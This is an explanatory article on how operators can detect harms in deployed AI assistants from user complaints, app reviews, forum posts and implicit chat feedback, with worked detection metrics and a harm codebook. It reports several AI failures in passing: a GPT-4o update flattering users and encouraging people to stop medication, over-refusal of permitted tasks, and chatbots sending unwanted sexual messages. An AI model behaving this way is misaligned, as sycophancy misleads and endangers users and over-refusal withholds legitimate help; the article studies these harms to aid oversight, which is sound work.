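# Using user complaints and implicit dialogue feedback to detect harms in deployed AI assistants

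## What complaints and conversational feedback can show

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models, and their conversations with users often last several turns. Companies test these models before release, but the tests cover only the uses that the testers thought of. Once an assistant has millions of users, much of the evidence about its faults comes from them. They click a thumbs-down, write to support, review the app, post a screenshot, or tell the assistant in the chat that it got something wrong. The operator (the company that runs the assistant) can use this evidence to find harms before anyone files a formal report.

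In April 2025, users exposed faults in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, by complaining online, without any system set up to support this. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) recounts their complaints that the new version encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI, which had not identified the faults beforehand, withdrew the update about a week later. The complaints worked because the problem seemed to affect everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. Dai and colleagues point out that many serious faults affect few people, and complaints about them would never spread that way.

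### Terms

Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-down on a recipe that left out the flour. Implicit feedback is evidence of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in what the user says or does next in the conversation, without anyone asking for a rating. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) give the example of a user who responds to a chart with "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", which implies that the first attempt fell short. A complaint is a statement by a user, in any channel, that the assistant did something wrong or unwelcome, such as a one-star review about an invented court case. A complaint can also be explicit feedback, like that review, or implicit feedback, like "no, that's wrong" typed into the chat.

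Three kinds of harm recur below. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, as when it calls a bad business plan brilliant because the user is clearly proud of it. Over-refusal is declining a request that the assistant's own rules allow. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports a likely case, in which Llama-2-7B-chat, an open model from Meta, refused nearly all requests to sort toxic messages into categories. An unsafe output is a response that harms the user or someone else, or makes such harm more likely, such as advice to stop taking prescribed medication.

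An incident report is a formal record of a specific harmful event, filed with a regulator, a public database or a company's incident process. For example, one entry in the public AI Incident Database records that police in New Orleans used banned facial-recognition software. Laws differ on what counts as an incident. A complaint doesn't have to meet any such threshold, so it can be vague, mistaken or trivial, and a single incident report may draw on hundreds of complaints.

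### Five steps from harm to detection

An operator learns of a harm through its users only if five things go right in turn.

1. The harm happens. A complaint can arrive with no harm behind it. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of a coding assistant used inside Google, note that a correct answer can frustrate a user who does not understand it.

2. The user notices. People may be content with an answer that is plausible and subtly wrong. Sycophancy tends to fail at this step, since a flattered user has little reason to object.

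3. The user expresses it. Someone in the middle of a task rarely stops to rate a reply: in the Google data, users clicked a thumbs button on 0.6% of turns.

4. The operator captures it. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations and left out deleted conversations, logged-out users, people who gave their age as under 18, deactivated or banned accounts, and everyone who had opted out of model training. For a study of usage those are reasonable choices. A harm detector with the same filters would miss every self-declared minor.

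5. The analysis recognises it. Operators increasingly hand the reading to a judge model, a language model that reads a conversation and labels or explains what went wrong in it. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, tested 26 models on replies that had drawn good or bad reactions from users of a Chinese assistant. The most accurate of them overall, Claude Opus 4.7, picked out 61.5% of the bad ones; DeepSeek V3 picked out 11.6%.

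*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) draws on 100,000 real conversations to examine invisible failures, where the AI fails but the user gives no overt sign that anything is wrong.

For a harm that did happen, the losses multiply:

P(detected) = P(noticed) × P(expressed, if noticed) × P(captured, if expressed) × P(recognised, if captured)

With invented values of 50%, 10%, 80% and 60%, the operator detects 24 of 1,000 harms. A perfect judge model would raise that to 40. With the original judge, getting twice as many users to speak up would raise it to 48.

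This is why researchers are interested in implicit feedback, which counts as expression even when the user didn't intend to report anything. In the Google study, 372 developers produced about 36,000 turns and rated roughly 200 of them. Nam and colleagues had a language model score the sentiment of each follow-up message. It scored about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive, which together is about thirteen times the share that users rated with the buttons. Hong and colleagues found a wider gap in 40,000 sessions, with 65 explicit dislikes compared with 10,337 cases in which the user repeated a request and 4,773 in which the user rephrased one.

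Not all of those 15,000 signals indicate harm. A user may repeat a request to get a second version to choose from, and Hong and colleagues concede that even sharing a reply can express either satisfaction or an intention to complain. Much of the dissatisfaction is also mild, and the most common fault in their benchmark was an overly long answer. Their pipeline removed sexual, violent and otherwise harmful content before it looked for feedback, so the resulting collection provides little evidence about unsafe outputs.

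### The channels compared

| Channel | Who can read it | Is the conversation attached? | How fast it arrives | Who is over-represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs buttons | The operator | Usually | Within seconds of the reply | People with a very good or very bad experience |
| Feedback forms | The operator | Usually, if the form opens from a reply | Within minutes | People willing to write an explanation |
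| Support tickets | The operator's support staff | Only if the user supplies it | Hours to days | Paying customers; account and billing trouble |
| App reviews | Anyone | No | Days or weeks, often after an update | Mobile users with strong opinions |
| Forum posts | Anyone | Sometimes, as an excerpt the poster chose | Hours for a viral fault; otherwise unpredictable | Enthusiasts; faults that are funny or shocking |
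| Conversation logs | The operator; researchers, if it releases them | The log is the conversation | At once, though analysis often runs in batches | Heavy users; nobody who opted out or deleted the chat |

The rows for support tickets and app reviews are based on how those channels ordinarily work. There is some evidence for the other rows. Thumbs ratings are scarce outside coding too. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) found that users of a research assistant that writes literature reports rated fewer than 2% of them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations, cautions that people who click are a self-selected group and may favour exchanges that went notably well or notably badly. Rates from thumbs data therefore do not carry over to general traffic, though trends within the data can still be informative. Thumbs data also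 had a practical advantage in that study because Anthropic keeps them longer than ordinary chats. Once the ordinary chats have expired, the rated ones may be the only ones left for a comparison across months.

Feedback forms let users explain their ratings, but the design of the form influences what they write. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, examined ChatGPT's feedback buttons and text boxes as of May 2023 and surveyed 526 users. They concluded that the interface encourages short, frequent, individual comments on performance and discourages discussion among users. Harms that people notice only by comparing their experiences, such as worse answers for speakers of one dialect, are hard to report this way. The respondents came from forums, social media and a paid survey panel, and more than three quarters were under 35, so we can't infer from the survey who sends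 feedback in general.

Forum posts are the easiest channel for an outsider to study and the easiest to misread. They can show that something happens but are a poor guide to how often. Zao-Sanders (2025) drew on Reddit, Quora and online articles to estimate how people use generative AI, and ranked therapy and companionship as the top use. Chatterji and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, classified a sample of ChatGPT messages and found that 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% were about games and role play. The two studies categorise use differently, and OpenAI was describing its own product, but the gap seems too large for the different categories alone to explain.

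### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Operators seldom let outsiders read their logs, and most public research on implicit feedback therefore rests on two collections from 2023 and 2024.

Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected the conversations in *WildChat* by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts machine-learning models and demonstrations. Users didn't need an account, but they had to agree on two successive screens that the team could collect and publish their chats. Between April 9, 2023 and May 1, 2024, the team gathered 1,039,785 conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses. They released the conversations with timestamps, country and a scrambled (hashed) version of each address. About 41% of the conversations have more than one turn, and only these can include a user's reaction to one of the assistant's replies.

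Zheng and colleagues collected LMSYS-Chat-1M from a site where they offered 25 models for free from April to August 2023. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two of their choice, or compare two anonymous models in the Chatbot Arena. Votes from the Arena were used to produce a public ranking, which attracted users to the site. About half of the million conversations are with Vicuna, an open research model that was the site's default. The release leaves out the votes, and *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) observes that it has less metadata than WildChat.

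People who visit a site to compare models behave like testers. Zheng and colleagues write that most of their users were hobbyists and researchers trying out the latest systems, and they found clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions, in which adversarial and explicit prompts come early. Liu and colleagues found that many of the LMSYS prompts that had earned praise were jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and that users gave the praise to urge the model on. Praise such as "great, continue" may therefore mark an unsafe output in these conversations.

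WildChat is closer to daily use than LMSYS-Chat-1M, and *WildVis* (2024), which describes a tool for browsing both collections, finds that WildChat leans more toward creative writing. It is still not a representative sample of the public. Zhao and colleagues expect that many of its users work in IT or came from particular Reddit communities, and they suspect that anonymity attracted people with something to hide. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 6.05% of user turns in WildChat, compared with 3.08% in a small sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M.

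A later and larger release, WildChat-4.8M, needs more care. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge late spikes in daily conversations and addresses, and limits its analysis to data from before September 2024 to avoid most of this non-conversational traffic. It also treats results about individual users with caution, because it can link their conversations only through hashed addresses. The models in all these collections are long out of date. Findings about how people object to a bad answer probably apply to newer models better than any figure for how often the answers were bad.

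### Measuring a detector

Suppose an operator has 10,000 conversations, of which 100 contain a harm, and a detector flags 150.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,810 | 9,850 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 60 of 150, or 40%. Recall is the share of real cases that the detector flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.48 here, and it is low if either one is low. Accuracy is useless for rare harms because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

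Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the harm is among all conversations, flagged or not. In this case it is 1%. With the same recall and the same rate of false alarms, the detector's precision would be about 98% on a test set that is half harmful, and about 6% on traffic where one conversation in a thousand is harmful. In an extreme case, Liu and colleagues tested a prompt for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on a set in which every labelled turn was implicit feedback. Precision was 100% because a false alarm was impossible. On complete conversations, precision was 61.1% and recall was 35.9%.

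Most detectors produce a score, and someone chooses a threshold above which conversations are flagged. In the example, a strict threshold might flag 40 conversations, 30 of them harmful (precision 75%, recall 30%), while a loose one might flag 400, 80 of them harmful (precision 20%, recall 80%). Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it summarizes the detector's performance as a number between 0 and 1. Random guessing scores about the base rate, so an area of 0.30 is well above chance when 1% of conversations are harmful but below chance when half are.

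Cohen's kappa measures how far two labellers agree beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose one human reader produced the flags in the table and another produced the "harmful" column. They agree on 60 + 9,810 conversations, or 98.7%. But two people who flagged 1.5% and 1% of conversations at random would agree on 97.53%. Kappa is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain: (0.987 − 0.9753) ÷ (1 − 0.9753), or about 0.47. Liu and colleagues reached 0.70 when two of them marked which turns contained feedback, and 0.60 when they had to name its type.

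WildChat provides a real example of a similar pattern. Zhao and colleagues ran two toxicity detectors over the user turns. Detoxify, an open-source tool, flagged 8.12%, OpenAI's filter flagged 6.05%, and both flagged only 3.73%. The two agree on about 93% of turns, yet kappa works out to roughly 0.49. When the team checked turns that only one detector had flagged, most were toxic. Either tool alone would have missed a good part of what the other found, and these figures don't include toxic turns that both missed.

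## Mining app reviews and public posts with aspect-based sentiment analysis

Anyone can collect app reviews, so researchers can study them without the operator's help. But a review often comments on several features and gives one star rating for all of them. Aspect-based sentiment analysis identifies the features a text comments on and labels the sentiment toward each as positive, negative or neutral. Finding harms this way takes six steps.

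1. Collect reviews with their date, app version and star rating.
2. Keep the reviews that are about the AI's behaviour.
3. Extract each aspect, the opinion on it and its polarity (positive, negative or neutral).
4. Map the aspects to a harm codebook, which is a list of categories with rules for assigning them.
5. Count the complaints in each category by app version and by week.
6. Have people read a sample and compare their judgements with the program's output.

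Suppose a user gives an assistant four stars and writes: "Love the app, but since the update it agrees with everything I say and won't answer health questions." Steps 3 and 4 should produce this:

| Aspect | Opinion in the review | Polarity | Harm category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app overall | "Love" | Positive | None |
| Agreement with the user | "agrees with everything I say" | Negative | Sycophancy |
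| Health questions | "won't answer" | Negative | Possible over-refusal |

This four-star review contains two complaints. Anyone who reads only one- and two-star reviews will miss both, and a program that gives the whole review one label may well label it positive. The complaint about agreement is hard to extract because "Agrees with everything I say" contains no negative word, and only the "but" shows that the user objects. The refusal is only a "possible" over-refusal because we don't know what the questions were, or whether the assistant's rules allowed it to answer them. "Since the update" seems to apply to both complaints, and the analyst can check it against the app version.

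Few reviews contain both praise and criticism, but a large collection still includes many that do. Chhetri, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *What Users Value and Critique*, analysed about 894,000 Google Play reviews of AI features in 292 apps and found 41,499 mixed reviews (about 5%).

### Coding by hand

Researchers used to do most of this work by hand. For *Examining User Reviews of Conversational Systems*, Atefi, Truelove and colleagues (2020) collected 100,252 reviews of 2,817 Alexa skills, the add-on apps for Amazon's voice assistant. Four of the researchers independently read the same 100 low-rated reviews to agree on a set of categories. The team then coded 1,000 reviews, half with one star and half with two.

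The complaints fell into 16 types. The most common were unwanted or uninteresting content (213 reviews) and trouble connecting to devices such as lights and cameras (189). Another 75 were about regressions, where a skill got worse after a change. The skill pages didn't show version numbers, so the researchers couldn't tie these complaints to particular releases.

None of the 16 types was specifically for harms. One reviewer asked Alexa about Dunkleosteus, a prehistoric fish, and heard a description of a sex show. The reviewer warned parents not to use the skill for such questions. Under the 16 types, this complaint would most naturally go with the misunderstood words, next to one that Alexa kept hearing "Lexus" instead of "Linksys". When analysts derive categories from the most common complaints, rare and serious ones can be left without their own category.

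### Collecting and filtering

Google Play reviews can include the app version, and researchers can retrieve old ones, but Apple's public feed offers only a limited number of recent reviews for each app. *Exploring the Ethical Concerns in User Reviews of Mental Health Apps* (Rahman and Chaudhry, 2026) used a final set of 65,948 reviews of five therapy chatbots from both stores, and only 3,087 came from Apple. The app version doesn't identify the model behind the app, because an operator can change the model on its servers without releasing a new version. Outside analysts should therefore also record the dates of any announced model changes.

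Most analysts discard very short reviews, since reviews like "great app" contain little information. Chhetri and colleagues dropped reviews with fewer than five words and reviews in languages other than English, which cut 3.9 million reviews to 2.2 million. But a five-word minimum would also remove a report of harm like "It encouraged my anorexia", which has four words. Analysts could quickly search the short reviews for words like "anorexia", "overdose" and "suicide" before discarding them.

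The next filter picks out reviews about the AI. Chhetri and colleagues tried nine open models and twelve prompts. The best combination reached an F1 of 0.94, using Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and a prompt with one worked example, a list of the app's AI features and an instruction to reason step by step. They included the feature list because models had been inferring an app's AI capabilities from its name.

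That score is probably slightly too high. Two of the researchers labelled just over 300 reviews, with a kappa of 0.71, and the team tested the models only on the 270 reviews where both had given the same label, which left out the hardest cases. The filter was also broad, since the team wanted to know what users thought of AI features in general. Someone looking for harms could limit it to reviews that describe something the assistant said, did or refused to do.

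Some analysts also filter by star rating. Munira and Manikonda (*The Day My Chatbot Changed*, 2026) collected 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, posted between May 2023 and September 2025. They analysed the language of the 53,927 reviews with one or two stars. Atefi and colleagues made the same choice when they coded Alexa reviews. Filtering this way saves work, but it would remove the four-star review above. Low-rated reviews can also contain warm language. Some of those for Character AI sounded affectionate, with phrases such as "used to love this".

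Public posts have no star ratings or version numbers, and how researchers collect them strongly affects what they find. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) gathered top-ranked posts and their comments from 51 Reddit communities, posted between November 2022 and June 2025. They kept posts that named one of seven chatbots, removed duplicates and dropped comments of ten words or fewer. This left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. Posts that other users ignored are largely missing, so the collection favours faults that many readers recognise or find entertaining.

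### Topic models, trained classifiers and prompted models

Analysts have three main ways to identify what a review is about. One is topic modelling, which finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same texts. In the classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), each topic is a list of words with probabilities, and each review is a mixture of topics. A topic with "pay", "subscription" and "free" is probably about price, but a person or another program has to decide what the topic means.

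Rahman and Chaudhry first trained LDA topic models with 5 to 150 topics and measured their coherence, which is high when a topic's main words tend to appear in similar contexts. Coherence peaked at 0.603 with 10 topics, but they chose 35, after which coherence dropped sharply. A second model then compared each topic's words with ethical principles such as privacy and autonomy. It assigned the closest principle if the similarity was above 0.5, and otherwise marked the topic as a possible new concern for people to review. The final list had 22 ethical aspects, half from existing frameworks and half new.

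Some of the matches are clearly wrong. One table assigns a topic with the words "free", "pay", "subscription" and "money" to human well-being, on the grounds that talking to the chatbot helps users to think positively. The topic about anxiety, depression and panic is number 35 in one table and 34 in another, so a numbering error may have paired some explanations with a neighbouring topic. Readers can't detect these mismatches from the final percentages alone.

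Topic models need no labelled examples and can turn up subjects that nobody thought to look for, but they have serious weaknesses for detecting harms. Chhetri and colleagues note that LDA often falters on short, informal reviews. LDA also ignores word order, and analysts usually remove very common words before running it. Many standard lists of these words include "not", so "does not answer health questions" can become identical to "does answer health questions".

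BERTopic, a newer method, converts each text into numbers that represent its meaning and then groups similar texts. It works better on short reviews, but some complaints may still be too rare to form a topic. Munira and Manikonda used BERTopic to find the main themes in the low-rated Character AI reviews. To study mental-health concerns, they searched for the word "mental" and listed phrases that recurred in those reviews, such as "high chance becoming addicted" and "mental health massive downfall". That search would miss a review like "I can't stop talking to it".

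To label polarity, Rahman and Chaudhry used a classifier trained on examples that people had labelled. It was based on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers often adapt to such tasks. Given a review and an ethical aspect, it labelled the opinion positive or negative. Its F1 was 0.86 on 13,200 reviews. That score measures only sentiment, which the classifier could get right even if the earlier steps had attached the wrong aspect to a review.

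Running a classifier on millions of reviews takes little effort, and a fixed classifier applies the same standard every month, which makes it easier to compare counts over time. Labelling examples takes more work. If 6% of posts are about safety, someone has to read about 1,700 posts to find 100 examples, and has to start again when a new kind of harm appears.

A prompted language model needs only instructions and perhaps a few examples. Chhetri and colleagues gave Llama 3 the app's name, a list of its AI features and the review. Their prompt set out these tasks:

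- Find the AI-related content, and return an empty result if it contains no issue or praise concerning the AI features.
- Summarise each point in at most three words and label it positive, negative or neutral.
- Return the summaries and labels in a fixed format that a program can read.

They tested this on 128 reviews that people had labelled as AI-related. The model recognised 122 of them and produced 213 aspect-sentiment pairs. Two readers agreed that 196 of the pairs were valid, a precision of 92%. The team did not count the aspects the model missed, so recall is unknown.

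Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to name the chatbot, categorize the risk, describe it briefly and quote the user. The model chose the right category for 87% of 200 entries that the team had coded by hand. Always choosing the most common category would have been right about 58% of the time, if the sample resembled the full results.

Prompted models can use the "but" in the four-star review because they process the whole sentence, and an analyst can add a category by editing the prompt. But their results depend on the prompt's wording. In the filtering test, Llama 3 scored 0.94 with the best prompt and 0.79 with one that listed explicit rules. Li and colleagues chose a small model because larger ones were too expensive for their collection.

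None of these studies compared the three approaches on the same reviews, and their accuracy figures are for different tasks. For rare harms, a prompted model is probably the best place to start, since it needs few examples and can separate two complaints in one sentence. Topic modelling can then reveal complaints that the existing categories don't describe well. Li and colleagues, for example, ran BERTopic on the short risk descriptions their model had produced. Once people have checked a few thousand results, a trained classifier could take over the routine counting.

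The output format matters as much as the choice of method. The three-word limit made the aspects easy to group, and Chhetri and colleagues could reduce 1.1 million pairs to 168,283 distinct phrases. But "told my father to stop taking insulin" and "suggested a herbal tea that did nothing" could both become "bad medical advice". A better model wouldn't solve this, because the instructions set the limit. Storing the user's own words next to the category, as Li and colleagues did, keeps the detail an investigator needs.

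Grouping phrases loses more detail. Chhetri and colleagues sorted 98,164 distinct negative phrases into 15 clusters. One cluster, "AI Misbehavior", which they described as "Ineffective and misuse of AI", covers 25,974 reviews. The label does not distinguish useless answers from dangerous ones.

### The harm codebook

A codebook tells people and models which category to assign, and it should name the harms that the analyst wants to find. A small one might look like this:

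| Category | Assign it when a user describes | Do not assign it for |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agreement, flattery or support regardless of the facts | Friendliness or politeness alone |
| Possible over-refusal | A refusal, a lecture or a change of subject in place of an answer | Usage limits, outages or paywalls |
| Unsafe output | Dangerous advice, encouragement of self-harm or unwanted sexual messages | Mistakes with no plausible route to harm |
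| Dependence | Trouble stopping, or the assistant taking the place of other people | Frequent use alone |
| Other behaviour | Wrong, forgetful or repetitive answers | Anything that fits a category above |
| Not about behaviour | Price, adverts, login trouble or crashes | Bad answers that the user blames on a cheap plan |

The categories apply to aspects of a review, so one review can fall into several. The "unsafe output" category would include the reviews in which users of Replika, a companion chatbot, reported sexual harassment.

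A general-purpose framework can split one harm across several categories. Li and colleagues classified the risks they extracted using the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Of these risks, 58.39% fell under validity and reliability, 16.35% under accountability and transparency, 9.27% under security and resilience, and 6.39% under safety. The rest fell under fairness, privacy and explainability.

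Sycophancy has no category in that scheme, so the totals for the seven categories don't show that it was in the data. Li and colleagues filed complaints that resemble it under different categories. One user wrote that Gemini will eventually agree that eggs are a dairy product if you insist. This was filed under security, as an example of manipulating a chatbot through its input. Two similar complaints were filed under safety. One came from a user with ADHD, who said that chatbots never questioned the premise that the user couldn't do something. The other was that ChatGPT helps people to "justify maladaptive behaviors" and to blame everyone else.

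The same caution applies to comparisons between products. ChatGPT accounted for a larger share of safety complaints than of all complaints, and the same was true of Claude for security complaints. However, many of the complaints about Claude concerned unstable service, which NIST's scheme groups with resistance to attack. The differences may also reflect who posts about each chatbot.

Sentiment doesn't show whether an aspect is harmful, so the codebook has to apply to praise as well as complaints. Li and colleagues quote a user who was pleased that Mistral's model was "very uncensored" and wrote good gore and sexual scenes. This may be harmless for a novelist, but the same praise would be a warning in an app for teenagers. Likewise, a user who writes "it always takes my side" may be happily describing sycophancy.

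Average sentiment makes the problem worse by hiding how many reviews are complaints. Rahman and Chaudhry scored each ethical aspect by averaging the polarity of the reviews assigned to it. Beneficence, the principle of doing good, appeared in 21.8% of reviews and had an average of +0.73. Safety appeared in 5.3% and had an average of −0.09. If each review counts as either +1 or −1, the share of negative reviews is (1 − average) ÷ 2, which gives 13.5% for beneficence and 54.5% for safety. Across the 65,948 reviews, each aspect would then have about 1,900 negative reviews, despite the large difference in their averages.

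Emotional dependency is a harm that can look like a benefit. Rahman and Chaudhry gave it an average sentiment of −0.37, but under the heading "Emotional Dependency/Compassion", which also covers a virtue. One of their tables links dependency to a topic with the words "chat", "friendly" and "response", but their discussion of the results describes the topic with that number as beneficence and well-being, with an average above +0.6. The numbering error may explain this mismatch too. Even with correct numbering, a user who writes "it's the only friend I need" is expressing positive sentiment about something that may be hurting them. A codebook should give dependence and compassion separate categories and record polarity in its own column.

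### Counting by version and week

Munira and Manikonda calculated the mean rating for each version of Character AI and subtracted the previous version's mean. They called a version a "shock" if its mean rose or fell by more than 0.3 stars. Ratings rose and fell repeatedly, and the falls were often larger than the rises. Reviews of shock versions expressed anger and sadness slightly more often than other low-rated reviews. The cut-off was about the average change between versions, so a fairly ordinary release can cross it. The cut-off also isn't adjusted for the number of reviews each version received, which tests for a real rise in complaints have to take into account.

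A mean rating is a poor way to detect any single harm. Suppose 2,000 users review a new version, and 24 of them complain about sycophancy and give one star less than they otherwise would have. The mean falls by 24 ÷ 2,000, or 0.012 stars, which nobody would notice. If the previous version had drawn three such complaints, a count by category would show a rise from 3 to 24.

Complaints unrelated to harmful assistant behaviour can still outnumber the relevant ones. In the Character AI reviews, Munira and Manikonda found themes such as login failures, adverts and slow performance alongside censorship and declining conversation quality. Chhetri and colleagues had instructed their model to ignore topics unrelated to AI, yet 31,927 reviews were in a cluster about price and access. The largest negative cluster, with 62,598 reviews, was about scanning problems in apps that solve homework from a photo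 or digitise documents. None of the 15 negative clusters was about sycophancy, and the closest to over-refusal was "Censorship", with 19,582 reviews.

The ranking of complaints depends on what the analyst counts. Chhetri and colleagues listed their clusters by the number of distinct phrases in each, and described censorship as less dominant. Price and access is about six times as large as censorship by distinct phrases (12,526 compared with 2,068), but only 1.6 times as large by number of reviews. People seem to complain about censorship in similar words, so counting distinct phrases makes it look smaller than it is. The number of reviews is the better measure for detecting harm.

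Shares have a similar problem. Suppose 40 of 2,000 reviews in a week mention sycophancy, which is 2%. The next week, a price rise brings in 2,000 extra angry reviews, and the share falls to 1% although the assistant hasn't changed. Dividing by the number of reviews about the assistant's behaviour avoids this. Reporting the raw count also helps, because a few reports of dangerous advice deserve attention whatever their share.

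Coordinated reviews can distort the count in either direction. Companies can buy praise for their own app or complaints about a rival's, and users who dislike an update can organise on a forum and post the same demand. One of the most common phrases in the Character AI reviews was "bring back old c.ai". Users may have been repeating a slogan or may have chosen the same words independently, and we can't tell which from a phrase count. If it was a campaign, they may still have meant what they wrote, but 500 reviews repeating a slogan are weaker evidence of a fault than 500 independent descriptions of it.

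Filtering by length and language, as Chhetri and colleagues did, would not remove a coordinated review campaign. An analyst can look for near-identical wording and for bursts of reviews within a few hours, then report the count with and without those reviews. Deleting them is risky because short, honest reviews often resemble one another. Having posted only one review is weak evidence of fraud, since 89% of reviewers in the Alexa data had done so.

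### Reading a sample

People should label the sample before they see the model's output, since a plausible label is easy to accept. Li and colleagues did this with their 200 entries. Their coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82 (a measure of agreement like kappa that can handle more than two labellers) and settled their disagreements before the model was tested. Chhetri and colleagues instead showed readers the pairs the model had already extracted, which is quicker but cannot reveal pairs the model missed. Munira and Manikonda grouped their topics by hand and gave no accuracy figure for the result.

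A random sample is a poor test of rare categories. If safety made up 6.39% of a sample of 200 entries, only about 13 entries would concern safety, and the model could get most of those wrong while keeping an overall accuracy of 87%. A better test would draw a fixed number from each category, say 50, and report the precision for each. The sample should also include reviews that the model labelled as ordinary praise and reviews that the filters threw out, because they may contain complaints like the two in the four-star review.

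## Why methods built for reviews fail on multi-turn conversations

People write reviews for strangers, so they name the fault and often explain it. In a conversation, they write to the assistant to get something done, and they explain little because the request and the reply are already on the screen. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) lists frustrated messages that students sent to ChatGPT, such as "thats still wrong" and "doesnt work, its a differnt sequence". Some also add a new instruction, like "thats not right. can u analyze everything more carefully to find the pattern".

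A review classifier would probably label a message like "thats still wrong" as negative, but it couldn't determine from that message whether the answer concerned a number puzzle or a drug dose. Many other messages from dissatisfied users contain no negative words.

### One fault, two forms

A three-star review might say, "Handy app, but it ignores length limits." A conversation may contain much less evidence of a similar fault. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT to write an Instagram bio for an Apple Watch shop. ChatGPT produced some promotional copy, and the user answered "SHORTER". The user had separately marked ChatGPT's reply as dissatisfying, but that one word was the only sign of dissatisfaction in the conversation.

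A review classifier would probably produce the first two columns below. The last column shows what a person could conclude from the whole conversation.

| | The review | "SHORTER" alone | "SHORTER" after the request and the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect | Length limits | None | Length of the bio |
| Opinion | "ignores" | None, or "shorter" with nothing to attach it to | Too long |
| Polarity | Negative | Neutral | Negative |
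| Harm category | Other behaviour | None | Other behaviour |

The message might not even reach the classifier, since a five-word minimum like the one Chhetri and colleagues used would remove it.

Context doesn't fully show whether "SHORTER" is a complaint. The user hadn't asked for a particular length, and someone who liked the first draft could also have typed it to get a version that fit a smaller space. The labelling scheme in *WildFeedback* (2024) separates feedback, which judges the previous reply, from refinement of a request, and it has a dissatisfaction label for mismatches of style, including short versus long. "SHORTER" could plausibly be feedback or refinement, and we know this user was unhappy only because they said so elsewhere.

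### Feelings about something else

Almost everything in a review of an assistant is about the assistant, so an analyst can usually treat negative sentiment as criticism. That assumption fails in conversations, where a user may write "I'm furious, my landlord kept my whole deposit" and ask for help with a letter without having any complaint about the assistant. An operator that counted negative messages would find many from people who use its product for legal trouble, illness or grief, however good the answers were.

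One remedy is to label the cause of each emotion as well as the emotion itself. *EmoWOZ* (2021) does this for conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and finding restaurants. It distinguishes emotions caused by the system, by the user and by outside events. A user who is upset with the system is labelled dissatisfied, or abusive if the message is rude, while a user upset by an event is labelled "fearful, sad, disappointed". *A Unified Approach to Emotion Detection and Task-Oriented Dialogue Modeling* (2024) notes that this separates reactions to the system from reactions unrelated to its performance.

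The emotion labels are less useful for finding complaints. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) argues that a fixed scheme can mislabel mixed messages, so a politely frustrated user might be labeled "apologetic". This could happen with a message like "Sorry, but that's still the wrong date". An operator could keep the question about the cause and replace the emotion labels with its own harm codebook.

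### Unstated aspects and earlier turns

Researchers developed aspect-based sentiment analysis on single sentences and documents. *DiaASQ* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2022) extended it to 1,000 conversations about mobile phones on Weibo, a Chinese social network. For each opinion, trained workers marked the phone, the aspect, the opinion and its polarity. For 22.2% of the opinions, these pieces were spread over more than one message, so a program that read each message separately could not have connected them.

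Those conversations are still easier to analyze than a chat with an assistant, because people were discussing a product with one another. The method requires the phone, the aspect and the opinion to each appear as words in the conversation. In the Instagram conversation, nobody wrote "length" or "your reply", so the method has nothing to extract.

Earlier turns can also reverse the apparent meaning of a message. Another user in the data that Saito and colleagues analysed asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, received ten, and then wrote "5 more". The last request looks like a sign of satisfaction, but the user had marked the ten suggestions as dissatisfying.

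### Labels without stars

Star ratings give researchers a rough check on a review classifier. If the classifier labels most one-star reviews as positive, something is wrong with it. Most conversations have no equivalent because users rate only a few with a thumbs button, so researchers need another source of labels.

Researchers can ask people who took no part in the conversations to read them. Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, collected 555 conversations with a commercial system that booked appointments and transferred callers to the right department. Three in-house experts judged whether each user was frustrated. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two labellers) of 0.48, and the team had to resolve the disagreements by hand.

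Researchers can instead ask the users themselves. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, gathered 307 conversations from 107 people, who marked 511 replies as dissatisfying and chose reasons from seven categories. Users most often chose poor understanding of their intent, and they rated inaccurate information as the most severe problem.

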